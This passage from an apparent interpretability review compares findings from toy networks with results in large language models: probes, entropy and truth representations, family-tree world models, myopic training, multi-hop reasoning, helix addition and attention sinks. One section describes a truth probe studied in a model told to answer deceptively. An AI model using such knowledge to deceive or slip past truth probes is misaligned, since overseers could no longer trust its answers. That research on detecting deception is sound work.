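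The recurrent state has room for far more than five names and years, so these models lost information they needed without running out of space. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that they learn to retrieve more slowly. The result supports the contrast between rereading information and carrying it forward, but only for information the model needs. No one has tested whether large recurrent models also drop useless information sooner, or whether a transformer drops it only when short of capacity, as the forum author suggests.

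### Decodable but not used

The conclusion that has transferred best is that a probe can find a variable the output does not depend on. One of the clearest examples is a model's representation of its own uncertainty. Uncertainty about the next token is usually measured by entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model with 80 layers. They grouped its activations by the entropy of the upcoming prediction and averaged each group. The averages formed a curve ordered by entropy, so the entropy was easy to decode.

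They then pushed the activations towards different points on this curve. If the model used the representation to set its uncertainty, raising the represented entropy by 0.5 should raise the output entropy by about 0.5, a slope of 1. The measured slopes were 0.011 in conversations and 0.035 on web text.

A related representation, which tracks surprise (how low a probability the model had assigned to the latest token), did have an effect. Pushing towards higher surprise raised the output entropy roughly as much as a slope of 1 would predict. But G. and Lindsey pushed along the surprise curve in layers 0 to 39 and along the entropy curve only in layers 4 to 20. In the entropy test, later layers might therefore have restored the original entropy, as they can restore the original board in Othello.

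Another reason entropy can be decoded is that it is a property of the output. Traces of it would probably appear as the model forms its prediction, even if no later step uses them.

Another of their experiments shows why it is necessary to specify the output when claiming that a model uses a representation. They asked the model whether researchers had written the opening of its answer. Replacing what the model had stored at the user's prompt with what it had stored at a different prompt could reverse its verdict. Making only the part of this change that lay along the entropy and surprise representations had no effect, while making only the rest had the full effect. The model therefore seems to use surprise when setting its uncertainty but not when giving this verdict.

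#### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction can affect the output even if many of the features it reads do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's and, separately, by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

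They then deleted features that ranked highly on both lists, an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe, and an equal number chosen at random. The table shows how often the model's answer changed, as a percentage.

| Test | Features deleted | High on both lists | High for the probe only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 16 | 13.0 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Average over five resamples | 23 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
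| Features chosen on separate data | 28 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

Deleting 54 features that were on both lists raised the figure to 27%. Deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's reading far more than deleting the features on both lists did, so much of what this probe detects has little influence on the answer.

The features on both lists had an advantage, however, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their predicted effect on the answer. Deleting the probe-only features still changed about six times as many answers as deleting random ones, so the model does use them weakly as a group. Some may also have been inactive on these questions, in which case deleting them would do nothing. When the researchers chose 16 features that contribute to the probe, taking activity into account, deleting them changed 17.6% of answers.

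### Internal models of a situation

Researchers have also applied the logic of the Othello edits to language models. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually answer questions about relationships that the text implied but did not state, even when the names were made up.

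The researchers then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a prompt in which Eve's mother was Daisy. The model answered as if Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. If the activations for Eve had carried the fact about her mother, the model should have named Daisy instead of Alice. The results were similar in every model and type of relationship tested, provided the model could do the task.

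By editing a small set of stored values, Qin and colleagues made a language model name Daisy as Beth's mother while it continued to name Beth as Alice's daughter. The model evidently uses different stored information to answer the two questions. This result supports the conclusion from Othello that a network's answers can depend on its internal model of a situation. It also supports the warning that such an internal model need not behave like a single consistent map.

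They did not compare relationships needed to answer a question with ones that aren't, so their results don't show whether language models represent the needed ones more strongly, as networks were found to do with Othello squares. Adding a relative whom no question mentions would be an easy way to test this.

### Computing for later tokens

Two groups have applied myopic training, which removes pre-caching, to real text. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the normally trained models gave the actual next token about twice as much probability, on a geometric average.

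Yet probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model. In the normal models, these features came mainly from the direct part of the gradient. This makes sense because knowing that the latest word is an adjective immediately helps to predict the next word. The exception was a feature for how far into the original story an excerpt came from, to which pre-caching began to contribute partway through training.

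Wu and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they trained GPT-2's smallest version from scratch on excerpts of 64 tokens.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 under normal training and by 1.93 under myopic training. The myopic model therefore got about 94% as much benefit, even though training had not prepared its activations for later use. This favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis over pre-caching.

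Normal training also seems to do little harm to prediction at the current position. Wu and colleagues trained another model that read the activations at earlier positions from a frozen, normally trained GPT-2, so its own weights were trained only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which was 0.02 lower than that of the normally trained GPT-2.

The gaps of 0.76 and 0.12 are not directly comparable because the two groups used different texts and model sizes and blocked the gradient in different places. In Wu and colleagues' version, later losses could still train the weights that extract information from earlier activations. Rofin and colleagues placed the block after that extraction, so later losses could not train those weights either. Part of their larger gap may therefore arise because the model extracts information from earlier positions less well, not because it lacks prepared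 features.

#### Does the gap grow with size?

Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with size, which is indirect evidence that larger models do more pre-caching. Training every model from scratch would have taken too much data, so the researchers started from normally pretrained models and trained them further on ten million short sequences. The myopic versions therefore began with any pre-cached features that normal training had produced. Myopic training doesn't directly penalise such features, so the measured gaps may be too small.

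The largest of these models is also small by current standards, and nobody seems to have published the same test on a much larger one. No test at this scale includes the other half of the toy design, which uses separate weights for early and late positions. Whether circuit sharing puts unneeded features into large models is therefore untested.

#### Look-ahead in Gemma 2

Probes can sometimes predict a token several places ahead from a language model's current activations. One test, by Rofin and colleagues, gave evidence against pre-caching as the explanation. They computed Q for the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, then fitted a linear map from the model's activations to tokens up to five places further on. Features with a high Q, which mainly affect later predictions, contributed less to this map than features that mainly affect the next prediction.

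A feature can help a later calculation without identifying a later token, as the marks in the Conditioned Majority task do. The features with extreme values of Q in Gemma were disproportionately related to code and other formal text, where storing information for later calculations seems plausible. But the pattern was rough, relied on automatically generated descriptions, and held for low values of Q as well as high ones.

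Experiments by Qin and colleagues also suggest that models often do a calculation only when its result is needed. The researchers compared the description above with one in which Alice has *mother* Beth, which makes Carol Alice's sister instead of her granddaughter. They took the activations for "has daughter Carol" from this version and inserted them into the original. If the model had already computed how Carol was related to Alice, this should have changed its answer to "sister". Most answers still fitted the original, so the models were combining the two relationships when asked. There were exceptions, especially in family trees.

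Large models may still plan. G. and Lindsey cite a 2025 study in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, chose the last word of a line of verse before writing the words leading up to it. This is evidence of look-ahead, but it does not show which part of the training signal produced that ability.

### Stored facts that a model cannot combine

In the toy experiments, ordinary transformers could not use a fact as the second step of a question if they had seen that fact only on its own during training. Pretrained models tested without written reasoning show a similar failure, but not in every case.

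*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. The models answered almost all the individual steps correctly, but only 11 to 14 of the 20 combined questions. Their typical mistake was to give the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark", which is what one would expect if a model completed the first lookup but not the second.

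Allen-Zhu tested the same skill with facts stated in the prompt. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then said that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and every other model scored within five percentage points of guessing. When the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text, the larger transformers lost most of their advantage.

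The prompt contains everything the model needs, so a missing copy of a stored fact cannot explain this failure. Allen-Zhu attributes it to the pretraining data and recommends including examples of such reasoning from an early stage. Qin and colleagues' larger models combined two relationships from a prompt, so the failure is not a general limit of transformers. Their models differed from Allen-Zhu's in size and training and were asked a different kind of question, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

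*Think Fast* (June 2026) found that state-of-the-art models could reliably follow five or six steps without writing down any reasoning. This rules out the broad claim that language models cannot chain steps internally. It is weaker evidence about the narrower toy result, which concerns facts that training never used as a second step.

Testing that claim requires knowing the training data. A model that correctly answers the question about *Hamlet* may have read text that links the play directly to Copenhagen. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training small transformers on invented biographies. The networks were up to 97% accurate on single facts, but close to 0% on two-step questions about people who had never appeared in text that combined facts. For people who had appeared in such text, accuracy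 on new questions was 76% with the best mixture of training text. Karmim and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Balesni, Korbak and Evans in which language models failed to combine facts learned from separate documents.

So the failure appears in language models, but the evidence that a missing copy in the upper layers causes it still comes mostly from toy networks. None of these tests compares an ordinary pretrained model with a looped one. Zhang and colleagues report that looping also helps on real-world language data, which is encouraging, but they did not test a large pretrained model.

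Some large-scale evidence supports the other conclusion about stored facts, that varied wording makes them easier to use. Nemotron-CC, the dataset in Allen-Zhu's runs, includes text that a language model has reworded. According to figures from Nvidia that Allen-Zhu quotes, 8-billion-parameter models trained on it scored 3 and 7 points higher on benchmarks than models trained on two datasets without rewording. But the datasets also differ in how their makers filtered them, so rewording may not account for all of the gain.

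### Adding with circles

Some pretrained models use periodic features to add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix. A helix is a circle stretched along a line, so a number's place on it can record both its size and its remainder after division by a fixed number. Interventions showed that the helix matters for addition and subtraction, and to some extent for multiplication, division and modular arithmetic. These results are stronger evidence that the models use the helix than a periodic pattern in the number vectors would be alone.

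Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the clock algorithm, turning the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum. By contrast, Nikankin and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics". On this view, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and together they favour the right answer.

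The accounts may conflict less than they appear to. A neuron that responds to sums ending in a particular digit follows a simple rule, but it could also be responding to a position on a circle with a period of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe individual neurons in terms of the helix, which supports this reading. If so, the disagreement is mostly about whether the neurons together implement one algorithm. The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms shows how hard that is to settle even in very small networks.

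### Idle attention heads

Many attention heads in language models put most of their weight on the first token of the text, even when it carries little information. Researchers call this an attention sink. A head that does this often adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so it is idle on that input. An idle head is an unused component rather than an unused representation. Deleting its output may leave the prediction unchanged, but that output need not encode any variable that a probe could decode.

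Sinks are still relevant because their cause can be traced to the form of attention. Most transformers turn a head's scores for the available positions into weights with the softmax function:

weight on position j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

An attention head's weights are always positive and add up to 1, so the head cannot give every position a weight of zero. If the first of four positions has a score of 5 and the others have scores of 0, the first receives 98% of the weight. If the content the head reads from that position is close to zero, the head's output is also close to zero.

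In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo and colleagues reproduced this in a toy task. The next token usually depended only on the current one, but after certain trigger tokens the network had to copy an earlier token. The copying head was needed only after a trigger and otherwise attended to the first token. Guo and colleagues traced the sink and the accompanying extreme activations to softmax and the optimiser Adam, and proposed replacing softmax with ReLU and Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent.

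*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) later tested the conclusion about architecture on a much larger scale. It added a gate after the attention step, which multiplies a head's output by a learned factor that depends on the input. The gate can turn a head off, so the head doesn't need to attend to a sink. This eliminated sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

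In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% when each head had its own gate, but only to 30.1% when all heads shared one gate value. This fits the explanation, because different heads need to be idle at different times. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that the gate must also depend on the model's current activations. Gates that were fixed, or that depended only on the position or the token, left strong sinks.

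*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the production model Qwen3-Next includes the gate, and that models without a gate develop their sinks during training. However, the evidence on gating covers only models of up to 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and newer models exceed both.

These results support the claim that softmax causes sinks, but they don't show that it makes heads idle. A head whose gate is close to zero contributes as little as a head that attends to the first token. The tests also changed the architecture but not the optimiser, so they don't show how much Adam contributes at this scale.

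### Verdicts

| Conclusion or expectation from toy tasks | Verdict | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|
| A decodable variable may be unused | Held | Entropy in Llama-3.1-70B; many truth-probe features in Gemma 2 9B had only weak effects |
| Editing an internal model of a situation changes the answers to match | Held | Family trees and other relationships in open models of up to about 70 billion parameters |
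| Small comparisons of architectures predict large ones | Held for performance, untested for unused representations | 64 training runs with up to 8 billion parameters |
| Recurrent networks lose information that transformers can reread | Held for needed information, untested for useless information | Recall of birth years from a prompt |
| Useless information survives until capacity runs short | Untested | No matching experiment |
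| Training prepares features for later tokens | Held in part | Small effect in GPT-2, growing up to Pythia 2.8B |
| Prepared features explain look-ahead | Failed | They contributed less than direct features in Gemma 2 2B |
| Shared weights spread features to positions that do not need them | Untested | No large model trained with separate weights for early and late positions |
| Varied wording makes stored facts usable | Held in part | Better results with reworded training text, but the filtering also differed |
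| A fact learned only by itself fails as a second step | Held in part | Small models often fail; the strongest follow several steps, with unknown training data |
| Networks add by rotation | Held in part | Interventions support a helix in three mid-sized models; the full algorithm is disputed |
| Softmax and the optimiser produce attention sinks | Held for softmax, untested for the optimiser | Gates remove sinks in models of up to 15 billion parameters |
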